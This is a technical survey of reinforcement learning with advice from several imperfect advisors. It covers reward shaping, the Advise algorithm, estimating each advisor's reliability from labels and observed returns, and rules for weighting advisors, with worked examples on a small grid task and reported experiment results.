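# Estimating advisor reliability and combining advice from several imperfect experts

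## An agent with its own reward and several advisors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that lead to more reward. This is slow, especially when rewards are rare, so researchers have long looked for ways to let the agent take advice as well. The advice might come from a person watching, a programmer's rule of thumb, or a model trained on a similar task. Some of it will be wrong, so an agent with several advisors has to learn how much to trust each one while it is still learning the task.

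Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea of advice-taking back to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959. They also describe a framework from around 1980 that split advice-taking into five steps: get the advice, convert it into an internal representation, make that representation usable, integrate it with what the agent already knows, and judge the value of the advice. They note that later systems often merge the last three steps into one. Merging them makes it easy to leave out the judging step, which an agent needs when its advisors disagree.

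An advisor here means any source of advice to the agent, human or not. Papers also say expert, trainer, teacher or oracle.

### The agent and its reward

A small example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) introduces the vocabulary. Five cells form a column. From top to bottom, they are a dead end, cells 1, 2 and 3, and the goal. Entering the dead end or the goal ends the attempt, which is called an "episode". Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0.

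The cell the agent occupies is its *state*. Moving up or down is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *return* from a state is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from cell 2 gets a reward of 0 on its first step and 1 on its second, for a return of 0.9. Discounting makes the agent prefer the short route. With γ = 1, as Murphy points out, up and down are equally good in cell 2, because the agent can still reach the goal either way.

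The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. An agent that flips a coin in every cell can expect about 0.38 from cell 2. The best possible policy gets 0.9. The *optimal value function*, V\*, gives the best achievable figure for every state. The *Q-value* Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For the column, with γ = 0.9:

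| Cell | V\* | Q\* for up | Q\* for down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

With this table, an agent would only need to pick the larger Q-value in each row, but it starts without the table and has to estimate the entries from experience. The simplest method plays an episode to the end and moves the estimate for each visited state a little towards the return that followed: V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)], where η is a small learning rate. The agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal. An agent that starts in cell 1 and chooses its moves by coin flip ends up in the dead end three times out of four. This matters little with five cells, but in a large maze the agent may wander for a very long time before its first reward.

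The agent's *own reward* is the reward it receives from the environment, not from an advisor. The *observed return* is the discounted sum of own reward that the agent actually collected from some state onward.

### Three forms of advice

The simplest advice is a label, such as "wrong" after the agent moves up from cell 2. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues built an algorithm called Advise on such labels in *Policy Shaping* (2013). It treats each label as evidence about which action is best in the state where it was given. Its main parameter is the *consistency level* C, the probability that a label is correct. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on the same kind of labels and the same C.

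An advisor can also score states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (2018), Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee gave their agent several such advisors, each a *potential function* Φ that assigns a number to every state. The scores might come from a heuristic, demonstrations, or a solution to a related task. The ideal potential function is V\*, so a perfect advisor for the column would give 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. A cruder advisor might just count the cells left to the goal.

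The remaining form is a recommendation, which can be an action, a shortlist of actions, or a whole policy. It differs from the other forms mostly in timing. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that feedback on an action comes after the agent has carried it out, too late to prevent it. A recommendation can stop the agent in cell 1 before it steps into the dead end. The policy that makes the recommendations need not be a person's. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) also allows for expert demonstrations, other agents' policies, and backup policies kept for safety.

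The form of advice is separate from the point where it enters learning. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four entry points: the reward, the value function, the policy and the single decision. State scores usually enter through the reward, but they can enter elsewhere. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), for example, an advisor can mark a grid cell containing a hole as probably not beneficial, and the method then adjusts the probability of the moves that lead there.

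Labels, scores and recommendations cover most of the work on weighing advisors, though there are other forms of advice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) works with six types of feedback, including comparisons, corrections and descriptions, and presents these as only a selection. Focusing on labels, scores and recommendations also makes it possible to define *reliability* concretely. It is the rate of correct labels for an advisor who gives labels, and how close the scores come to the true values for an advisor who scores states.

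### The composite reward

Many methods bring advice in by adding it to the reward. With N advisors, the agent learns from

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ wᵢ Hᵢ(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state the action leads to, R is the own reward, Hᵢ is the term that advisor i supplies, and wᵢ is that advisor's weight. This sum is the *composite reward*. Najar and Chetouani give the version for one advisor, R′ = R + βĤ, in which Ĥ is a learned model of a person's feedback and the weight β decays over time. Decay limits how long a bad advisor can interfere. It does the same to a good one, since a fixed schedule takes no account of whether the advice was any use.

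Labels fit awkwardly into this sum, because somebody has to decide how many points "right" is worth. When Griffith and colleagues set up a reward-based rival for their algorithm, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points and settled on 100 for a small Pac-Man game and 1 for a small Frogger game. With perfect labels on every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and the tuned rival 0.54, on a scale where 0 is a learner without advice. (The teacher was simulated, so this is a comparison of algorithms and not of how people teach.)

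A worse problem than tuning is that an advisor free to add any reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a well-meaning advisor to the column adds a reward of 0.5 each time the agent steps down from cell 2 to cell 3. Walking from cell 2 to the goal now returns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, but shuttling between cells 2 and 3 forever returns about 2.63, so an agent that learns the best policy will never reach the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment recounted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), where a reward meant to guide a simulated cyclist led it to ride in circles.

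Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward. The cure is to pay for the change in an advisor's score between two states:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains a bonus when it enters a high-scoring state and loses it when it leaves, so it gains nothing by going in circles, and the best policy stays the best no matter how poor the scores are.

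The column shows how good scores help the agent. Suppose Φ = V\*, with a score of 0 for the two cells that end the episode. In cell 2, moving down earns F = 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0, and moving up earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.171. In the other cells too, each correct move totals exactly 0 and each wrong move is negative once the agent's own reward is added, so the agent can learn that it went the wrong way without having to reach the goal.

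Potential functions are also easy to combine. If the weights stay fixed during an episode, a weighted sum of several F terms equals the F term of the weighted average score. Gimelfarb and colleagues rely on this. Their agent averages its advisors' scores before each episode and updates the weights afterwards with Bayesian model combination.

The restriction makes advice harder to express, though. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that experts find it much more natural to express advice as an arbitrary reward than as a potential function. A person who can tell a good move from a bad one may not know what number to assign to a state.

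### How advisors go wrong

A *noisy* advisor makes random errors around the truth. Griffith and colleagues assume this kind of advisor, one that knows the right answer but whose advice is sometimes garbled on the way to the agent. Noise is the easiest fault to tolerate, because independent errors average out as labels accumulate. It can still do a lot of harm to a learner that doesn't allow for it. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), learners whose advisor was right 95% of the time behaved much like learners with perfect advice, but at 80% they behaved much like learners with no advisor at all. Advise, which takes C as an input, still gained a little in both games at 80%, with labels on only half the actions. The tasks differ, so the comparison only suggests that knowing an advisor's error rate helps.

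A *biased* advisor errs in the same direction every time, so asking again doesn't help. Suppose an advisor gets cells 2 and 3 right but always scores cell 1 at 1.2. Moving up from cell 2 then earns +0.18 on every visit, while moving down earns 0. Real advisors are often noisy as well. Gimelfarb and colleagues described one advisor they tested, a small neural network for a pole-balancing task, as both biased and noisy.

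An *inverted* advisor is consistently wrong more often than right. The pure case is Φ = −V\*, which they also tested. In cell 2 it turns the penalty of 0.171 for moving up into a bonus of the same size. Such an advisor is dangerous to an agent that trusts it, but an agent that has learned the advisor is inverted can reverse its labels, so labels with C = 0.1 are as informative as labels with C = 0.9. Labels are useless only when C = 0.5, because each one is then a coin flip.

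A *strategic* advisor chooses when to be accurate, in order to gain influence and then misuse it. It might give correct advice at ninety-nine harmless junctions in a maze and false advice at the one that matters, and 99% of its labels would still be correct. The assumption of an honest advisor behind a faulty channel excludes this case, and the experiments of Gimelfarb and colleagues don't include it. Their grid-world advisors were the optimal value function, a sensible heuristic, a constant zero, random numbers and the negated optimum. The scores these advisors give don't depend on how much the agent trusts them, so a weighting rule that sorts them correctly has not been tested against a strategic advisor.

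### Judging an advisor

An agent can compare its advisors with one another. If four label an action "wrong" and one labels it "right", the agent trusts the fifth less. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) estimates each trainer's C from the labels by expectation maximization, which alternates between guessing which labels were correct and re-estimating how often each trainer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) also treats C as unknown and estimates it during learning. This comparison needs no reward, so it can begin before the agent has ever seen the goal. But it treats agreement as accuracy, so two advisors who copied the same bad heuristic will outvote one who is right.

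The agent can also compare advice with what happened. Suppose one advisor scores cell 2 at 0.9 and two others score it at −0.9. The agent walks down from cell 2, reaches the goal and collects 0.9, so the majority was wrong. The comparison can reveal this however many advisors agree, because the agent's own reward comes from outside the pool of advisors. Gimelfarb and colleagues use this kind of comparison, and it is the main subject from here on. However, the observed return also depends on how well the agent played. The coin-flipping agent averages 0.38 from cell 2, which makes the advisor who truthfully said 0.9 look far too optimistic.

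That leaves three questions. How reliable is each advisor, given the returns so far? How much weight should the agent give an advisor of that reliability? If the reliability estimate is wrong, which guarantees about what the agent learns still hold?

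## Estimating how often an advisor's right-or-wrong labels are correct

Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm treats an advisor's consistency level C as known and infers which action is probably best. The methods that estimate C use the same probability model but must infer C and the best actions together.

### From labels to a policy

Suppose an advisor has labelled one action in one state "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action really is the best one, every "right" was correct and every "wrong" was a mistake, so the chance of this record is proportional to Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If the action is not the best one, the roles swap and the chance is proportional to (1 − C)ᵘCᵛ. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the labels change the odds that the action is best:

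[C / (1 − C)]^Δ, where Δ = u − v

Only the net count Δ matters, so one "right" and one "wrong" cancel out. With C = 0.8, each net "right" multiplies the odds by 4. If the odds start even, two net "right" labels raise them to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

Griffith and colleagues then assume that the advisor has exactly one best action in mind for each state. A "right" for one action now counts against all the others, and the probability that action a is best becomes

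π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions) ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(s,a)

The last step divides by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the net counts in the state, a factor that is the same for every action. The result, π_F, is the *feedback policy*.

The agent also has a policy π_R, learned from its own reward. In the original version it comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value in place of a single estimate. The agent draws from these distributions many times and counts how often each action comes out on top. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

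π ∝ π_R × π_F

In cell 2 of the column, down is correct. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to up and 0.4 to down, and an advisor with C = 0.8 has labelled down "right" twice and up "wrong" once. The feedback policy favours down by 4² to 4⁻¹, or 64 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities by these odds gives down a weight of 0.4 × 64 and up a weight of 0.6 × 1, so the agent now goes down with probability 0.98.

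A reviewer of the paper objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that C already accounts for this, because when C is near 0.5 the feedback policy is almost flat and multiplying by it changes almost nothing. This holds if each source expresses its own uncertainty correctly and the two are independent given the true answer. Bayesian Q-learning did not meet the first condition. It became certain too quickly, and the researchers had to tune an exploration parameter by hand to compensate.

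### How Advise performed with C known

The tests used a simulated advisor working from hand-labelled best actions. It commented on each move with probability L, and each comment was correct with probability C. The Pac-Man game had a 5×5 grid, two food pellets and one ghost. Frogger had a 4×4 grid, two cars and two water hazards. Where a state had several equally good moves, the researchers subtracted 10 points from all but one, so the assumption of a single best action held.

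The three rival methods all turned labels into points. Reward shaping added the points to the reward. Action biasing added them to the Q-values, but only when the agent was choosing a move. Control sharing used the labels to choose the move some of the time and left the rest to the agent. All three gradually reduced the labels' influence on a schedule.

Each cell below gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second, on the scale where 0 is a learner without advice.

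| Method | Every move labelled, C = 1 | One move in ten labelled, C = 1 | Every move labelled, C = 0.55 | Half the moves labelled, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

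The columns follow the values of L and C printed in the paper. Its titles for the two middle cases contradict those values, and its text attributes the −2.87 to inconsistent labels, so the paper may have swapped those cases. Either way, Advise never did noticeably worse than the learner without advice, while every rival did at least once. But in Pac-Man with C = 0.8, action biasing and reward shaping both beat Advise. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives the labels too much influence, which can help when labels are plentiful.

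The comparison slightly favors Advise, which received the true C in every case, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. But a follow-up test suggests that the other methods also need C to be tuned well. In Pac-Man, action biasing with 1,000 points per label beat the learner without advice at C = 0.8 but fell far below it at C = 0.55, where the best number of points was zero. The best number of points depends on C, but there is no formula for calculating it from C.

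In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped when C = 0.8 and half the moves were labelled. The other three methods made almost no difference, because their fading schedules suited the smaller game and the labels lost their influence too early.

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed most of the benefit, while assuming 1.0 made learning faster than assuming the true value. They still warn against large overestimates, because at C = 1 the formula rules an action out completely after a single net "wrong" label. Later labels can correct the mistake if labels are frequent, but if they are rare the agent may permanently rule out the best action. They advise using the closest overestimate, which is hard to do without already having a decent estimate.

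### Estimating C with the agent's own policy

To count an advisor's correct labels, the agent would need to know which actions are best, which is what it is trying to learn. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* recounts how Dawid and Skene addressed a similar problem in statistics in 1979, using expectation maximization to estimate the true labels and each labeller's error rates together. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* applies this technique to Advise, and also uses the agent's own experience of the task, which provides information that the labels alone do not.

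The method treats "this action is optimal" as a hidden yes-or-no variable. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels an advisor has given the action. The algorithm starts with C = 0.5 and then alternates between two steps.

The E-step computes P₁, the probability that the action is optimal, from the labels and the current estimate of C. The agent's own policy serves as the prior:

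P₁ = π_R C^Δ / [π_R C^Δ + (1 − π_R)(1 − C)^Δ], and P₀ = 1 − P₁

The M-step re-estimates C:

C ← (P₁h⁺ + P₀h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

The "right" labels are correct if the action is optimal, and the "wrong" labels are correct if it isn't. The M-step therefore computes the expected share of correct labels. This E-step comes from an earlier version of the method, in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, and uses only the labels on the action itself. The later version also uses labels on the state's other actions, but the two versions give the same answer when those actions have no labels.

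The agent's own reward affects the estimate through π_R, the policy the agent builds from the returns it has observed. Because π_R is the policy before the advice is multiplied in, an advisor's labels can't directly raise its own estimated reliability. They can still do so indirectly, because the advice influences which states the agent visits and learns about.

### One set of labels, two verdicts

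Suppose an advisor has labelled an action "right" four times and "wrong" once, so Δ = 3, and the agent's policy gives the action a probability of 0.7. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so P₁ is also 0.7, and the M-step gives C = (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 5 = 0.62. At C = 0.62 the labels count as evidence for the action, so P₁ rises to 0.91 and the next M-step raises C to 0.75. After a few more rounds, C is close to 0.8.

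If the agent's policy had given the same action 0.3, the estimates would have run the other way:

| Agent's probability for the action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The same five labels can therefore point to a good advisor or an inverted one, depending on what the agent currently thinks of the action. An advisor who is usually right about a good action and one who is usually wrong about a bad action produce the same labels, and only the agent's policy can distinguish them. Even if the agent gives the action a probability of only 0.51, repeated rounds raise the estimate to about 0.79, so the output looks much more confident than the belief it is based on.

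This matters most at the beginning of learning. In a game with four moves, an agent with no preferences gives each move a probability of 0.25, well under one half, so "right" labels count against the advisor and "wrong" labels count in its favour. This is partly reasonable, because most moves are not the best one and a good advisor will mostly say "wrong". But a single action this early in learning is very weak evidence of the advisor's reliability.

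### Averaging over states

The estimator deals with this by averaging. Each time the agent experiences a state and action with an estimate C(s, a), it updates one overall figure for that advisor:

C ← C + α[C(s, a) − C], with α = λₛₐ / (λₛₐ + λ)

Here λₛₐ is the precision of the new estimate (one over its expected squared error) and λ is the precision of the running average. This α gives the smallest expected error when the two estimates' errors are independent.

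The true precisions are unknown, so the method substitutes the sum of the absolute Q-values of all the actions in the state, multiplied by the number of labels there. Q-values start at zero, so states that the agent knows nothing about get almost no weight, as they should in the example. This substitute is crude because it fails if the Q-values start out large, as the researchers acknowledge, and because a large Q-value can also be wrong.

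Each update multiplies the old precision by 0.98 before adding the new one, which keeps α from falling to zero. If all the states are equally informative, the newest estimate eventually gets about 1/50 of the weight, so the average can follow an advisor whose reliability changes slowly.

The main test again used the small Pac-Man game, with eight simulated advisors. Their true C values were evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.9, and each gave labels 20% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes, all eight estimates converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than both a plain Q-learner and an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every advisor.

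Tests with one advisor at a time show where a fixed value does its damage. With estimation switched on, an advisor with C = 0.2 helped about as much as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learned to read its labels backwards. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) still describes the method by this ability to exploit advisors who are systematically wrong. With C fixed at 0.8, each label from the 0.2 advisor multiplies the odds by 4 in the wrong direction, and the researchers report a severe effect on performance. (They give these results as learning curves, without totals.)

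Small Pac-Man was an easy test for the estimator. A plain Q-learner can master the game by itself, and the simulated advisors' answers came from such a learner after 10,000 episodes, so the agent's policy was bound to become a good basis for judging them before long. The earlier study used a less tidy task, in which a wearable device chose between low-power and high-power ways of recognizing its wearer's activity. The two advisors were classifiers that used infrared sensors and depth cameras. The estimated C of both rose during training, which the researchers attribute to the agent increasingly finding the feedback consistent with what it had learned. A low early estimate may therefore reflect how little the agent has learned more than how unreliable the advisor is, which is a problem for any method that judges advisors by the agent's own results.

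When the agent can't judge the labels itself, a system can estimate trust from the advisors' labels alone. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) take this approach in *MTIRL*, arguing that judging advice by environmental reward works badly when rewards are very sparse. Each advisor starts with a trust of 0.5. After each action, the system weighs the labels to reach a verdict, then raises its trust in the advisors who agreed with the verdict and lowers its trust in those who disagreed. The changes are larger when the verdict is more decisive. In a simulation with 50 advisors and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where each advisor answered about a tenth of the questions, this method was more accurate than a majority vote, a trust-weighted vote or a purely Bayesian rule. It requires more than half of the advisors to be better than the base rate.

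### A distribution in place of a single estimate

An estimate of 0.8 from five labels looks the same as one from five hundred. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single number with a Beta distribution over each advisor's C. The distribution's two parameters act as counts of correct and wrong labels. Beta(90, 10), for example, is equivalent to having seen the advisor give 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and its mean is 0.9. The distribution narrows as the counts grow.

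The method uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated joint distribution by simpler pieces and updates them in turn. Given the current beliefs about which actions are best, it computes the expected number of correct labels from each advisor, summed over all states:

correct labels = Σ [q₁h⁺ + q₀h⁻]

where q₁ is the current probability that the action is optimal and q₀ = 1 − q₁. It adds this sum and the matching sum of wrong labels to the advisor's tally. It then updates the beliefs about the actions, with the agent's policy as the prior once more, and repeats until the numbers settle. The formula is the M-step's numerator, except that the evidence from all states goes into one tally before anyone draws a conclusion about the advisor. The earlier method reached a verdict for each action and averaged the verdicts.

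The starting tally strongly affects the estimate. All the advisors in the experiments began at Beta(90, 10). With that prior, the five labels from the example give an estimate of about 0.90 whether the agent's policy gives the action 0.7 or 0.3, because the prior favors the advisor so strongly that the policy has little effect. The estimate no longer flips from 0.8 to 0.2, but it also stays too high for longer when an advisor is bad. One of the four simulated advisors in the grid games had a true C of 0.3. Even if the agent could judge every label perfectly, it would need about 200 labels from this advisor before the mean fell to 0.5.

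The researchers first tested the estimator in Pac-Man with true C values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Agents that estimated C did well at all four values, while agents that assumed C was 0.8 did poorly when that was wrong. But the best result came from agents that assumed 0.8 when it was true. Estimating C therefore works less well than knowing it, and an agent that already knows its advisor's C should use that value.

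### Choosing what to ask

The agent can also use the same probabilities to find where a label would help most. After an episode, it asks the advisors about the most uncertain actions it took. To measure uncertainty, it estimates p, the probability that an action is optimal, by combining the labels so far with its own Q-values, which it treats as normal distributions that narrow with each visit.

Ordinary entropy for a yes-or-no question is highest at p = 0.5. With four actions that is the wrong place to look, since an action at 0.5 is already a clear favourite. The method therefore rescales p before computing the entropy:

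p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(n − 1)]

where n is the number of actions. With n = 4, the entropy is now highest at p = 0.25, where the agent has no idea. At p = 0.7 it has dropped to about 0.54 bits out of a possible 1.

The grid game experiments compared this with asking about randomly chosen actions and with getting no labels. The figures are areas under the learning curve, so higher means faster learning.

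| Task | No labels | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.91 | 632.02 | 660.77 |
| Taxi | 201.33 | 209.19 | 209.75 |
| Frozen Lake, random map | 0.00 | 32.88 | 34.76 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.24 | 38.30 | 38.59 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | −0.01 | 31.38 | 35.14 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.00 | 19.12 | 26.40 |

Most of the gain comes from having any labels at all. Choosing the questions well adds 38% on the hard Frozen Lake map, which is a maze, but almost nothing in Taxi. The researchers think that targeted questions help when a task has bottlenecks. Where many routes work, the agent may be uncertain between several good moves, so asking about them helps little.

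They also tried the method on insulin dosing, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The agent had to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Five simulated advisors, with C values from 0.9 down to 0.3, gave labels about 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage of time in this range over all 2,000 training episodes.

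| Simulated patient | No labels | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

The differences are large and in the same direction for all three patients, but three patients and five random seeds make a small study. The results are also better evidence about labels and questions than about estimating reliability. Outside the first Pac-Man test, the study has no agent that receives the same labels and assumes a fixed C, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the Beta distributions. The method also stores a separate value for every state and action, which the researchers say does not scale to more complex environments.

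### Labels from people

Apart from the wearable device's two classifiers, the advisors so far were all simulated and made mistakes independently and at random. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with labels from 26 human volunteers. Everyone watched the same recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agent then learned from each person's labels separately, with C set at 0.7 for everyone. A simulated advisor also labelled the same recordings. The scores are averages over 1,000 games of learning.

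| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the simulated advisor to outperform the human advisors. It did worse because it knew only one winning strategy and labelled every departure from it "bad", including moves that also won, while people accepted several good strategies. This result is encouraging for using Advise with a rough guess at C, but it reveals a problem with the definition of C. If "correct" means agreeing with a single best action, a person who approves of two good moves will look unreliable, and an estimator that assumes this definition could rate the better advisor lower.

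Cederborg and colleagues also point out that human mistakes are probably not independent. Someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. With C = 0.7, Advise calculates odds of nearly 13 to 1 that a move is right after three "right" labels. If all three come from one misconception, they provide no more evidence than a single label, which gives odds of 7 to 3.

People were also silent about 30% of the time. Learning improved when the agent took silence to mean "good", even if the volunteers had been told it would mean "bad". The recordings may partly explain this, because they showed play that was much better than random, so calling every move good also beat calling every move bad.

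*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that earlier studies found people prefer rewarding an agent to punishing it. This habit is a problem for any single value of C. For example, an advisor might say "right" to 95% of good moves and also to 40% of bad ones. A "right" from this advisor multiplies the odds by only 2.4, while a "wrong" divides them by 12. If good and bad moves are equally common, the advisor's C is 0.775, and Advise would use a factor of 3.4 for both labels, giving too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. Keeping two error rates for each advisor would fix this, as some methods for combining crowd labels already do, but it doubles the number of values to estimate from the same labels.

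Right-or-wrong labels may not be the best thing to ask people for. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) reports an experiment with human participants in which an algorithm that took verbal instructions could earn more reward than policy shaping and frustrate people less.

Frustration also matters when an agent chooses which questions to ask. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which a learner asked its human teachers a steady stream of questions, and some of them reported that they would "turn their brain off". The simulated advisors in the glucose experiment kept the same C however often the agent asked. A person's C might fall during a long session, and the agent would be asking about the moves it was least able to check.

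## How an advisor's weight falls as its estimated reliability falls

An agent needs a rule to turn its estimate of C into a weight, which is how much one piece of advice influences the agent. In Advise, the rule is that each net label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). Other methods use different rules, so two agents with the same estimate of an advisor's reliability may follow its advice to very different degrees.

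### Log-odds for labels

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so under Advise every label is worth

w = ln[C / (1 − C)]

A "right" adds w to the log-odds that the action is best, and a "wrong" subtracts it. To go from an even chance to 95%, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, which is a log-odds of 2.94.

| C | Weight of one label | Net labels needed to go from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
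| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 8 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 3, all "wrong" |

The formula is older than Advise. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits it to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is the best way to weigh votes on a yes-or-no question. Their result assumes that the voters err independently, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that whoever counts the votes knows every voter's C.

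Berend and Kontorovich also measure how much each advisor contributes to the group. An advisor with reliability C and weight w adds (C − ½) × w to the group's total, and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−total/2). An advisor with C = 0.9 contributes 0.88 and one with C = 0.6 contributes 0.04, so it takes about 22 of the weaker advisors to match the stronger one. Near C = 0.5, an advisor's contribution falls much faster than its weight. Lowering C from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the weight but cuts the contribution to a quarter.

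These results assume that the agent knows each advisor's true C. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which wrong estimates make the verdict less accurate. Three advisors have C values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. With the correct weights (0.41, 0.41 and 2.20), the third advisor always decides the verdict, which is right 90% of the time. If the agent believes the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, any two advisors who agree can outvote the other one, so the weighted vote becomes a plain majority vote and is right only 79% of the time.

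Bai and colleagues prove that the average damage is limited when the errors in the estimates average to zero. They also find that underestimating an advisor usually does less harm than overestimating it. The shape of the log-odds suggests one reason. If the true C is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the weight, while an estimate of 0.7 subtracts only 0.54.

The case for underestimating C is stronger with several advisors, because an inflated weight can let one advisor outweigh a better one. Griffith and colleagues' finding that overestimating C sped up learning seems to contradict this, but the agent in that test had only one advisor.

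### Inverse variance for scores

An advisor who scores states has no C. The natural measure of its accuracy is its expected squared error, σ², and the matching weight is w = 1/σ². If the advisors' errors are independent and average out to zero, this weighting gives the combined score with the smallest expected squared error. (The precision-weighted average of C over states, described earlier, is the same rule.)

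Suppose one advisor scores cell 2 of the column at 0.9 with a typical error of 0.1, and another scores it at 0.5 with a typical error of 0.2. The weights are 100 and 25, and the combined score is 0.82. Doubling the error cuts the weight to a quarter, but the weight never reaches zero. The inverted advisor, which scores cell 2 at −0.9 when the truth is 0.9, still gets a weight of 0.31 and moves the combined score away from the truth.

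The variance used to weight an advisor should be measured from the true value, but it is easy to measure it from the advisor's own average score instead. The biased advisor from the first section always scores cell 1 at 1.2, when the true value is 0.81. Its squared error is 0.15, which gives it a weight of 6.6. An agent that measured the spread of the advisor's scores would find a variance of zero and give the advisor infinite weight.

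*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (2019) uses this kind of weighting to combine a person's corrections with the agent's own policy, but treats the covariance of the corrections as fixed. The balance can therefore shift as the agent becomes more certain, but an unreliable person gets the same weight as a reliable one.

### Exponential weights for a running record

Log-odds and inverse variance both depend on how accurate the advisor is. Exponential weights depend on how much it has cost so far:

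w = exp(−ηL)

where L is the advisor's total loss to date and η is a rate that the designer chooses. Say each wrong label costs 1 point, η is 0.1, and two advisors are wrong 10% and 20% of the time. After 100 labels they have lost about 10 and 20 points, and the better advisor has 2.7 times the weight of the other. After 1,000 labels the losses are about 100 and 200, and it has 22,000 times the weight. Neither advisor's accuracy has changed. With log-odds, the weights would have stayed at 2.20 and 1.39 throughout.

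Exponential weighting therefore suits an agent that wants to do nearly as well as its best advisor, and it has guarantees of this even when an adversary picks the losses. It pools evidence poorly, because an advisor who is right 80% of the time gets almost no weight. Berend and Kontorovich note that online learning, where such rules belong, is far more adversarial than their setting and leads to very different weights.

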